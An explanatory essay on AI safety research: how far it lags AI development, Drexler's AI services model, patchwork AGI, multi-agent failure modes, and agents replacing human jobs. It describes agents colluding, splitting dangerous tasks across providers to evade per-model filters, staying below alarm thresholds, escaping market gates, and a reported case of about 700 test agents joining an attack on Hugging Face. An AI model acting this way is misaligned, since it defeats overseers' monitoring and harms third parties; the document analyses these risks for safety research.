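Hernández-Orallo and colleagues inferred that safety researchers react to whatever already dominates the field and neglect everything else. They contrasted this with engineering, where people more often think about safety from the start. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) write in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review of the safety literature, that safety work on earlier technologies, from aircraft to the internet, also evolved in reaction to each new one. If so, AI safety resembles other safety fields in this respect. But a delay that aircraft designers could tolerate may be too long for AI, where five years is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

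### Pairings that hardly anyone studied

The researchers also counted how many papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each pairing of a safety issue with a technique or artefact. Agents appeared with by far the widest range of issues. Coverage of other artefacts had large gaps. Papers on confinement dealt mainly with optimisers, organisms and extractors, and seldom with dialoguers, estimators, providers or extenders. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned that these last four might also learn to exceed their limits. Developers have since turned dialoguers into agents and had to build sandboxes for them.

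The papers discussed adversarial attacks only in connection with neural networks, and scalable supervision and value alignment only in connection with reinforcement learning. Few papers connected Bayesian or evolutionary methods with any safety issue. Some of the gaps are harmless. For instance, no papers linked reinforcement learning with privacy, but reinforcement learning seldom uses personal data.

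Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore recommended that every safety paper declare which issues, techniques and artefacts it covers, which it leaves out, and why. A reader could then tell whether a solution does not apply to another form of AI or has not been tried there. They also advised against setting safety priorities by what is popular among researchers, because the harm a system can do depends more on how widely people use it. Digital assistants were already in wide use, and the press wrote about them more than researchers did. But press articles that touched on safety mentioned conversational systems less often than articles about AI in general did.

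Researchers can look for gaps without waiting for a literature to form by using the list of safety-relevant properties that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2019. The list covers the system itself, how its environment can affect it, and how it can affect its environment. A second, more exploratory list includes properties such as when a system exchanges signals with the world. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumed that the system and its environment take turns, as in chess, but a robot in a kitchen has to deal with signals that can arrive at any moment, including halfway through an action.

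### How far to trust the figure

The 1,500 safety papers cover 48 years, or about 31 papers a year and roughly two a year for each group of techniques. The early decades probably had fewer, and the study's main examples of delay come from the 1980s and 1990s. With numbers this small, a handful of papers can move a peak by several years. A moving average smooths the curve but adds no information. The researchers say the small sample may be why the safety curves swing more widely than the others.

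The example of agents is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares a rise in AI research with a peak in safety research. Elsewhere, the study reports that agents became the dominant artefact in AI research in 2000. Measured from then, the delay until the safety research peak in the early 2000s could be a year or two. Even a true delay between the two peaks would not mean that safety researchers started late, since they may have started on time and continued after other AI researchers had moved on.

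Another problem is that keyword matching counts papers on belief revision as safety research, even if the logicians who wrote them weren't concerned with safety. Belief revision, which falls under the category of problem shift, is the study of how a reasoning program should change its conclusions when it learns new facts. So part of the apparent delay for knowledge representation may only reflect when belief revision was popular.

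The AI Topics database had gaps. It showed no link between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, although safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage) is mainly a problem of reinforcement learning. The grid worlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 already included a test of it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspected that the database did not cover the places where such work appears, and the later review supports them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of scientific papers in November 2023, followed the citations of 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers after reading them. Safe reinforcement learning was one of the four main clusters, and unsafe exploration was the fifth most common of eight types of risk, ahead of adversarial attacks.

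The 2020 study makes it plausible that safety research trails AI research, since four separate curves all suggest it. The estimate of a five-year lag is much less certain.

### What newer counts add

Newer measurements depend on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, from a Georgetown University project that tracks research, lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. That is 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66 percent over the period. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a much narrower definition, limited to work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Of these, 2,182 qualified, and the yearly number rose from 34 in 2020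 to 1,282 in 2025. Safety research is a large, steadily growing field under the broad definition but barely existed in 2020 under the narrow one, so the two would give quite different dates for when it took up a given subject.

The narrow count is more useful here because one can compare it with the rise of language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. In Silva's data, safety papers jumped a year later, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, or from 1.5 to 4 percent of all accepted papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a similar count on the forum LessWrong, puts the safety share at three large conferences at 0.3 percent in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026.

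A one-year delay is close to the shortest that data from annual conferences can show, and the two studies cover different sets of conferences. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a five-year delay. A delay also matters more when a subject grows quickly, and the number of language-model papers roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025.

Most new safety work focused on the form of AI that had just become dominant. According to Silva, research on attacking, defending and restraining models grew from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers between 2020 and 2025, as the field moved to large language models. Agent foundations, theory that MIRI hoped would apply to any architecture, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. There were about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the area did not shrink, but hardly any of the people who joined the field chose to work on it.

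Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) reach a more favourable verdict in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers on AI ethics and described safety research as mainly anticipatory, because it concentrates on risks from AI's growing abilities. Their selection favours that result, since most of the safety papers came from a list of 35 organisations and some individual researchers, and several of the organisations were founded to study future risks. Safety research could also be anticipatory in this sense and still trail AI research, because a researcher can study a future harm, such as an AI that deceives its developers, using only today's language models. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether safety researchers anticipate future forms of AI.

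### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are the best recent test because they are new. *Agentic AutoSurvey* (2025), which uses language models to write surveys of language-model research, dates the early work on tool use and planning to 2022 and more sophisticated multi-agent systems to 2023. Three quarters of the papers in its survey of agents appeared in 2024. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) says security researchers began to turn to agents in mid-2023, as developers were starting to release language models that could use tools. These rough dates suggest that security work began about a year after the early work on agents, but before most of the research on agents had appeared.

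*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers 116 papers, of which 63 date from 2021 to 2024, 31 from 2025 and 22 from the first four months of 2026. Preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations to be included and later ones needed none, so the survey probably undercounts the early papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which analyzes more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, lists both safety and agent systems among the themes that AI research is moving towards.

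This one-year gap can't be compared directly with the five-year gap in the 2020 study, because that study mostly compared peaks, while the dates for agents are starting points. Khanbayov and Kurban still list agentic AI among the topics that may be about to surge, so research on agents has probably not peaked yet, and the gap between peaks can't be measured until it does.

Agents may also have been an easy case for safety researchers, because they run on the same language models that researchers were already studying, and the companies that build them employ many of those researchers. When a new system uses a familiar technique, researchers can reuse their tools and access. If developers adopted an unfamiliar technique, researchers would first have to learn how it works, and the delay could be longer.

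Safety researchers have been slow to study what happens when many AI systems interact, even though the technique is familiar. Delaney and colleagues found that by July 2024 Google DeepMind had published papers on such interactions in general, but not on their safety. Silva assigned 19 of the 2,182 safety papers to the subject. The true number is somewhat higher, because each paper could have only one main topic and the count leaves out workshops, where new subjects often appear first. But multi-agent systems are not a new subject, and the curves of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AI research on them had already peaked around 2000.

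## Many AI services joined into one online system

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI developers were moving toward a collection of services that would have general ability as a whole, while each system in it remained limited. Companies were already selling services such as translation, speech recognition and internet search, and he expected the list to grow until it covered almost everything people want done. His AI services model did not require the single machine that most 2010s writing on the dangers of advanced AI had imagined, one that pursued goals in the world and rewrote itself to become more intelligent.

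### How services add up to general intelligence

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The task is usually bounded. For example, a translation system takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. Drexler liked this example because a good translator needs wide knowledge, including sport, chemistry and why people act as they do, but the job is still narrow. Further training for quality and speed makes the system better at translating and tends to remove any computation that serves another purpose. A system could therefore know more than any person and still only translate.

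If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing networks, preparing data and writing tests. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs. Drexler imagined a set of development services that would interpret a client's request, ask about anything unclear, propose a design, build and test it, then monitor the product in use and improve it. Better tools would help make still better tools, so progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself.

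With development services included, the collection can keep adding new abilities. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, and he pictures all possible tasks as a floor that the services cover like tiles. The system sends each request to a service that covers it. If there is a gap, a development service creates a new service, so the first request of that kind takes more time and resources. Once few gaps remain, the collection can do whatever a single general agent could do.

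In the services model, development services improve AI by making products for others, and those products already do the useful work. This removes two reasons people had given for expecting self-modifying agents. A system that improves AI would not naturally turn into one, and such agents would not be so useful that somebody was bound to build them. An agent that learns only from its own experience also learns inefficiently. A lone self-driving car learns only from its own journeys, whereas a manufacturer can pool millions of miles of driving a day, train a better version, test it and send it to the whole fleet. The cars themselves need not learn at all, just as, Drexler points out, an expert who could no longer form lasting memories would still be an expert.

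This closely follows the train-then-deploy pattern, so evaluation before release would work well for most of his services. He thought somebody would probably build self-modifying agents, because the services would make it easier and many people want to see it done. But he expected the world to have highly capable services by then, which could help keep such agents in check.

### A pump, from request to sale

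Drexler uses engineering design as an example. Suppose a farming cooperative wants a cheap irrigation pump. A conversational service talks to the farmers, looks at their sketches and writes an informal description: the pump should lift water eight metres, run on a solar panel and need only hand tools for repairs. Another service turns this into technical specifications and consults the farmers when two requirements conflict. A design service then proposes pumps, a simulator works out how each would perform, and a scoring service compares the results with the specifications. This loop repeats until some designs score well, and a shared library stores them for later projects.

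Separate services now look for faults. One has learned from news, court records, fiction and other texts what people tend to object to, and it warns that the pump would be noisy at night. The farmers choose a design and a factory makes it. A sales service, which is not in Drexler's example, writes the advertisement and answers buyers' questions. The developers use reports on pumps in use to improve the design service.

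Each of these services stops when its part is done, and none has the goal of filling the world with pumps. Asking the farmers for their approval adds little time, because finding out what they want is already part of designing a pump.

The sales service is the weak spot because companies that keep whichever sales services sell the most may end up with the ones that best mislead buyers, even though no service has any goal beyond its task. Drexler warned about this kind of competition and compared it to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of their effect on health. He also acknowledged that criminals could use AI services, that someone could build a dangerous agent with them, and that connected services might begin to behave like an agent nobody had designed. He had no solution for this last problem and recommended further study.

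### One general model or many narrow ones

One objection is that a single general model may be more efficient than thousands of narrow ones, since what it learns for one task can help with others. Drexler replied that putting every ability into one system doesn't make any of them simpler. A single machine that designs pumps still has to interpret the request, generate designs and test them, but nobody can see those steps. He also thought specialisation would be worthwhile. He said he would be surprised if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all of human knowledge. As evidence, he cited a translation network in which a managing part sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts had specialised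 during training without being assigned specialties.

His prediction about specialisation now looks wrong. Developers found that one network, pretrained on text, could translate, write programs and give advice, often better than systems built for one purpose. The expert networks were weak evidence for it, because they were all parts of a single model that one developer trained and released as a whole. His point about hidden steps is still sound, but it concerns how easily people can inspect a system, and customers mostly pay for how well it works.

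Another objection is that users want agents. A business owner would rather hand over a whole job than put together a dozen services. A coordinating service could give the owner a single point of contact. Drexler agreed that people would want systems that plan and act, and he counted bounded agents among the products that services would build. But he argued that there would be little demand for agents with open-ended goals of their own. People pay for specific results, such as having a car driven or a theorem proved, and economic and military competition rewards those results.

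Competition could still push people to give up control, but Drexler distinguished quick decisions from strategic ones. Machines will guide missiles and trade shares because milliseconds matter. A leader choosing a strategy has more time, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

These replies make the model hard to refute. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. If every agent that people buy counts as a service, no amount of demand for agents can prove him wrong. Researchers can still test whether the agents stay bounded. A coordinating service with a large budget, no deadline and an instruction to increase profits would be very close to the agent he hoped to make unnecessary, and he called agents that maximise money a particularly difficult problem.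 Companies are now trying to build single agents that do a person's whole job, which is also hard to call a bounded task.

### General models sold as services

By 2026, developers were selling AI as a service, but many of the services ran on the same few general models. A company that wants a translator and a programming assistant can call one model over the internet with two sets of instructions. The two products differ in their scaffolding, tools and access to data, and sometimes in light fine-tuning.

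Common standards make it easier to connect AI services. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to link AI systems to data sources, and Google published the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 to let agents pass tasks to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that these standards will produce a new layer of the economy in which agents deal with other agents. This layer can be planned or arise spontaneously, and it can be open to the human economy or closed off from it. If nobody plans it or closes it off, AI agents take part in the existing economy.

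In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, although some were already trading assets worth millions of dollars or recommending actions to military commanders.

Drexler was largely right about how companies would organise the work. They release models with fixed parameters, sell access to them and keep development separate from use. He was wrong to expect a great variety of narrow systems, which matters for safety because he relied on that variety to stop AI systems from conspiring.

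### General intelligence as a patchwork

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived Drexler's idea as a hypothesis about how AGI might first appear. They suggest that the first AGI could be a "patchwork" of agents that each lack general intelligence but together can do what people can do. The hypothesis requires no new technique, so it is compatible with DeepMind's assumption that the current paradigm will continue.

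Their example is a financial report. An orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, asks one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. A third runs code to analyse the trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The group may also work without an orchestrator. Agents could organise themselves like a company, where people work towards a common plan, or like a market, where prices combine what many traders know although nobody has planned the result.

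Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents rather than one because the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This explains why there would be many agents, but not why a group could do more than its best member. If the best model can do everything the cheaper models can, giving them the easy work saves money but adds no ability. The group gains ability only if its members have something the best model lacks, such as a special tool, private data or enough working memory to handle a thousand documents at once. In the financial example, the agents differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with all of the tools could probably write the report. Whether a patchwork or a single model reaches AGI first therefore depends on how widely the tools, data and other resources that agents need remain spread among different owners.

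If a patchwork did form, it might do so quickly. The network stays sparse while connecting agents takes a lot of work, but once standards make it almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. A better orchestrator could also suddenly make the whole network more capable, without anyone training a new model.

It would also be hard to notice because there would be no single system to test and no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems, over a wide enough range of subjects, that no member can solve alone. They also suggest looking for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Some members of the group might be people, since a network could hire human experts for narrow or physical jobs while the agents continued to set the goals.

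### How interacting agents fail

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when rival sellers keep prices high. They also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely.

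| Condition | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which leads to misunderstandings, deception or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or connections changes the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice among competing agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops, as in the "flash crash" of 2010 |
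| Problems of commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, so they miss agreements that would benefit everyone |
| Emergent agency | Systems that are harmless alone acquire new goals or abilities as a group |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new weaknesses and new kinds of attack |

To show how miscoordination can arise, the team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to make driving decisions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described each road scene to both copies, and each then chose what to do. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, typically by not clearing a path. Copies without the fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

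The researchers built this clash into the experiment, so the results don't measure how often such clashes will happen in practice. But they show that agents can each follow a sensible rule, want the same outcome and still block the ambulance. Training each driver to suit its own country made the pair perform much worse. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where there is no time to talk. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents can pursue their own side's interests more effectively.

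Piatti and colleagues studied conflict between agents using GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a resource. The agents fish in a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or run factories that pollute. Each agent gains by taking more, but if they take too much in total, the resource collapses. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource going in only 54 percent of runs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But greater ability does not remove the incentive to take more, and agents that faithfully serve different owners will face that incentive whenever their owners would.

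Drexler thought that highly capable AI systems that answer questions and check each other's answers would have difficulty colluding to deceive people if the group is large, one honest member can expose the rest, the systems differ in training and aims, and each decision is a one-off that the others can't observe. Designers have reasons besides preventing collusion to create these conditions, since a varied group of critics catches more mistakes. Pricing algorithms in a small market meet hardly any of the conditions, because a few similar sellers set prices repeatedly and can see each other's prices. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

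In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and warned that these readers were often unreliable.

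On Drexler's account, the group's size and mix of models should have made collusion harder. But many of the agents had the same objective, they could build on each other's work over several days, and the attack did not need everyone to take part. About 500 agents stayed out of it but did not prevent it. The case is fairly consistent with his list of conditions, but it weakens his claim that designers can easily create them, because OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated and they were not.

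Copies of the same model would remove another of his conditions. Suppose that two checkers each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred. If they are copies that overlook the same faults, the pair will still miss one in ten. Hammond and colleagues therefore list similarity between agents as a cause of failures that happen everywhere at once. Tomašev and colleagues mention that copies have the advantage of being less likely to work against each other. The same similarity also makes it easy for copies to cooperate on things people don't want.

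### What tests of single systems miss

If dangerous abilities come from the connections between systems, every component can pass its tests while the whole remains dangerous. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its 2025 safety plan that safeguards on a single component would no longer block such abilities. A filter on one company's model checks only the requests that model receives. If a group of agents splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts and sends them to different companies, no filter receives the whole task.

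Evaluation before release has a similar problem, because the network doesn't exist until after release. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests, claims that nobody can predict collusion, spreading errors or information leaks between agents from tests of single agents. This is a little too strong, because anyone who knew which rule each driver had learned could have predicted the blocked ambulance. In practice, though, different companies may have trained the drivers, and neither may know what the other taught.

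Testing every combination of services soon becomes impossible. A thousand services form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the list changes whenever someone adds or updates a service. Small errors also add up. If each service is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 services gets everything right only 82 percent of the time.

Training AI on human feedback can lead to harm even when the training works as intended. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user would rate the assistant highly. But if everybody had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. Each assistant is aligned with its own user but harms other people, who don't rate it.

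If each network holds only a small part of a plan, interpretability tools and monitors that read one agent's chain of thought will find little. But the agents often communicate in ordinary language, which people can read much more easily than the numbers inside a network. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of hidden reasoning. METR reconstructed much of the July incident from messages and transcripts, but only weeks afterwards. To prevent harm, an overseer would have to know which channels the agents are using and read them as fast as the agents write.

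### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the market where agents meet. Gates would separate this market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, and check every exchange with the outside. Each agent would have an identity traceable to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky job, it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers like those of a stock exchange would slow or stop the agents when, for instance, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

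Fees discourage agents from spoiling what they share, much as a pollution tax does. For example, if an agent adds text to a common database and 95 percent of it repeats what is already there, the agent pays a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

The market rules are one of four layers of defence, alongside minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation such as liability law and compulsory standards. Much of today's safety research would apply to the minimum standards. To enter the market, an agent would have to resist manipulation, behave well on its own and stop on command. Even the stop command would need more work, because it would also have to stop every task the agent had passed on to others. Research on single agents would therefore help make a network safe, but it would cover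 only part of the problem.

The researchers acknowledge several difficulties. The market is valuable only if agents can affect the real world, but any channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. Human approval of important actions may fail if the agents produce more requests than people can read. Safety checks take time and computation, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for a safety certificate. Agents may also learn to stay just below the level that triggers an alarm, so the researchers would keep those levels secret. Whoever controls the central registers and alarms would have great power, and a person or a group of agents could try to seize it.

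Many of these measures don't exist yet, and Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiment showing that the measures would work together. The market also protects only against agents inside it. Its builders would have to persuade or force companies to use it, but agents can join the ordinary economy without anyone's permission, through the unplanned route described in *Virtual Agent Economies*.

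## Software agents that take over human jobs

Drexler's AI services stop when a task is done, but most employers hire people for jobs, which continue after any one task is finished. A job brings tasks that nobody listed in advance, along with passwords, colleagues and some duty to speak up when something looks wrong. An agent that held a whole job would create new difficulties for safety methods, even if it ran on the same language model as a bounded service.

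### One desk, automated in three ways

A clerk who pays a building firm's suppliers compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, asks about anything odd and sends the payment.

The firm could give the clerk a program that highlights suspicious lines on invoices as she reads and adapts to the mistakes she tends to miss. She still decides what to pay. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), call such a program an AI extender. They define an extender as something outside the head that works so closely with a person that it improves her thinking, and whose removal takes away all of that benefit or more. The clerk would lose more than the benefit if her own skill had declined while she used the program. After five years, she might catch fewer errors without it than she did before it arrived. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also list a smart navigator and a memory assistant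 for people with dementia as extenders.

A firm could have a program do one task for an employee. She sends it a folder of invoices, and it returns a spreadsheet of amounts, due dates and mismatches. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this outsourcing, and they use translation to distinguish it from extension. Someone who submits a whole novel to a translation program and accepts the result has outsourced the work. In extension, someone who knows a little of both languages leaves the easy sentences to the program and corrects the rest, and may get a better translation than either could produce alone.

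The firm could instead let the clerk go and give an agent her mailbox, login and authority to pay. Each morning the agent would work out what needs doing, chase missing delivery notes and answer suppliers who complain about late payment. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for a person A with an extender E, and A ← E when E has replaced A.

Most of the dangers of an extender concern the person who still does the job. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect that people would still hold the user responsible for mistakes, because she is in control, and that this could dilute the developer's responsibility. They also fear that lazy users and profit-seeking companies will produce extenders that take over more and more of the thinking until the user loses control. They recommend building extenders that can be removed without disabling the user. An extender can also come to replace someone in effect without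 any change to the software, for example if a clerk starts approving every suggestion without reading it.

### The worker as a copied brain

Before language models, the most detailed account of software that replaces workers was *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). Hanson, an economist, assumed that engineers would one day scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. This brain emulation, or em, would have the memories and mental habits of the scanned person. He thought cheap ems might arrive within about a century. He also assumed that nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them, so people could copy an em or change its speed but could improve it only by small tweaks. He then used standard economics to work out what would follow.

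An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Each copy would start with the same skills and memories, then have its own experiences. Hanson expected "spurs" to do most of the work. A spur is a copy made at the start of the workday that retires or ends when the day is over. It costs a half or a third as much as a lasting worker, but the employer gives up whatever the em would have learned from the task.

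Ems (emulated human brains) could run at different speeds, and faster ones would cost more to run. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. Slowing an em down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson took a thousand times human speed as typical for working ems, which would let them finish an eight-hour workday in about 29 seconds.

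His argument about wages follows from copying. In an interview with Gizmodo, he said that once people can make em computers quickly, the wage for a type of job must fall to

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *e*,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *e* is whatever extra payment it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Suppose that hardware costs $5,000 a year and training costs $100,000. Leaving out *e*, a single em must earn $105,000 in its first year to cover its costs, but each of 10,000 copies needs only $5,010. A human clerk can't live on that. Hanson estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks were available. He assumed competitive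 markets with little regulation, and he agreed that minimum wage laws could keep wages higher.

Many of Hanson's other predictions assume that ems would behave like people. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) questioned this assumption. Employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, and the critic saw no reason why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If so, the behavior of typical people is a poor guide to how ems would behave, and a world of ems would differ less from a world of other AI than Hanson claimed. Hanson did expect selection to matter, and in his scenario most wages go to copies of about a thousand people, who are as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state.

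### The drop-in worker

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and language models have made his order of events look unlikely. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) described a "drop-in remote worker" that developers could build from such models instead. It would join a company like a new employee, exchange messages with colleagues, use the company's software and spend weeks completing a project on its own.

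He thought models were already clever enough for much of this but "hobbled" in obvious ways. On a set of agent tasks from METR, for example, the same pretrained GPT-4 network scored 5 percent by itself, 20 percent with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40 percent with a better version of that training plus tools and scaffolding.

Aschenbrenner argued that three more improvements would turn a chatbot into a colleague. First, the model needed onboarding, because GPT-4 was like a clever new employee who had not read any company documents. He suggested giving it all the relevant documents and messages to read. Second, it needed to work on a problem for longer. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens before it became incoherent, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, but a project of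 several months would take millions. Third, it needed to operate a computer as a person does, with a screen, email and video calls.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that drop-in workers could cause a sudden jump in economic effect, which he compared to a sonic boom. Companies have to rebuild their procedures to use weaker agents, which takes a lot of work, but they would not have to do this for a drop-in worker. Drop-in workers might therefore arrive before most companies had made much use of weaker agents. Companies would then have had little time to learn from small accidents before handing over whole jobs.

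He thought it plausible that by 2027 such systems would be able to do practically every job that people can do remotely. But he acknowledged that progress could stall for lack of training data or yield only expert chatbots.

### Which of Hanson's inferences carry over

The wage formula applies to any worker that can be trained once and copied cheaply, including a drop-in worker. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a condensed version of Aschenbrenner's essay, gives his figure of up to 100 million human-equivalent workers after a few more years of growth in computing capacity. But part of the training cost is specific to each employer. What an agent learns from the building firm's files is useless at a bakery, so for that part *n* may be one. A developer with few competitors could also charge far more than the hardware costs, and the savings from the low wages that Hanson predicted would then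 go to the developer as profit.

Hanson's idea of a spur, a copy made for one short task, also applies to software agents. A language-model agent with fixed parameters is already close to a spur, since it starts each session from the same state and its network keeps nothing afterwards. Hanson imagined police spurs that search private records, report only violations of the law and then end. An auditor could use a copy of an agent in the same way.

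The speedup predicted for ems (emulated human brains) applies less well to language models. Hanson's ems could run up to about a million times faster than people because the brain does many things in parallel and each of its steps is slow. A language model produces its tokens one after another, and extra chips shorten each step only up to a point.

Inferences about an em's character don't carry over to a language model, because a language model is not a copy of a particular person. An employer who hires an em, or brain emulation, of an experienced accountant knows roughly what she can do, what kinds of mistakes she makes and what she would refuse to do. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people and then from training that no person has gone through. It can solve a hard tax problem and then pay the same invoice twice, a combination that would be strange in a person.

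Hanson's ems also age, and after a few centuries of experience they become too inflexible to compete and have to retire. A network with fixed parameters does not age in this way, but its developer may replace it with a new version, which changes the character of every copy on the same day.

Hanson expected employers to test ems (emulated human brains) in simulations that the ems could not tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation would suspect a test and behave especially well. This works only as long as the worker can't recognise a test, and language models are getting better at recognising them.

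A language model is in one respect easier to make safe than an em, or emulated human brain. Hanson assumed that nobody could usefully redesign an em, but developers can retrain a language model when they find a fault. They can also test the agent on ten thousand made-up invoices before it handles a real one, which would be impractical with a new human clerk.

### Delegation between people and machines

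Critch and Krueger offer a way to describe such arrangements without deciding whether the software is an agent, a tool or a copied mind. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the relationship between people and AI as delegation. They sort it by the number of human stakeholders, which they name first, and the number of AI systems. A company counts as a single human if it is united enough for the AI system to treat it as one. For the accounts desk, the four cases might look like this:

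| Delegation | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | The owner of the firm has one agent that pays the bills |
| Single/multi | The owner has one agent that pays, one that orders materials and one that checks both |
| Multi/single | Two partners who disagree about spending share one agent |
| Multi/multi | The agents of many firms order from, bill and pay each other |

According to Critch and Krueger, most research on catastrophic risks from AI had concentrated on single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. They argued that this case would not last, because once such a system is powerful, its makers have a reason to sell copies, rivals have a reason to imitate it, and outsiders want a share of the control. Drop-in workers would make this happen quickly, because they are designed for any firm to install.

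Safety research on a single agent teaches researchers things they will need for harder cases, but it may also convince companies that the agent is ready to sell. Those companies would then create a multi/multi situation that nobody has studied. Critch and Krueger imagined that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance very quickly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

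People might still manage such a change without much technical preparation. Critch and Krueger cite the precedent of the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. The First World War is a counterexample, because generals had machine guns but used tactics from an earlier age. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which precedent fits AI, but they recommended preparing for many people and many systems as a precaution.

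They wrote that for delegation to succeed, people need to understand what a system will do, instruct it, and take back control when understanding and instruction fail. All three become harder when the system takes over a human job.

### What changes when the clerk is gone

When the clerk outsources a single task, she sees the result the same afternoon. An agent that runs the desk for a month may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks its work, and later steps build on earlier ones. If it files a new supplier under the wrong name on the second day, it may send that supplier's reminders to the wrong firm for weeks. Giving human feedback is also harder, because the owner would have to judge a month of work instead of one answer.

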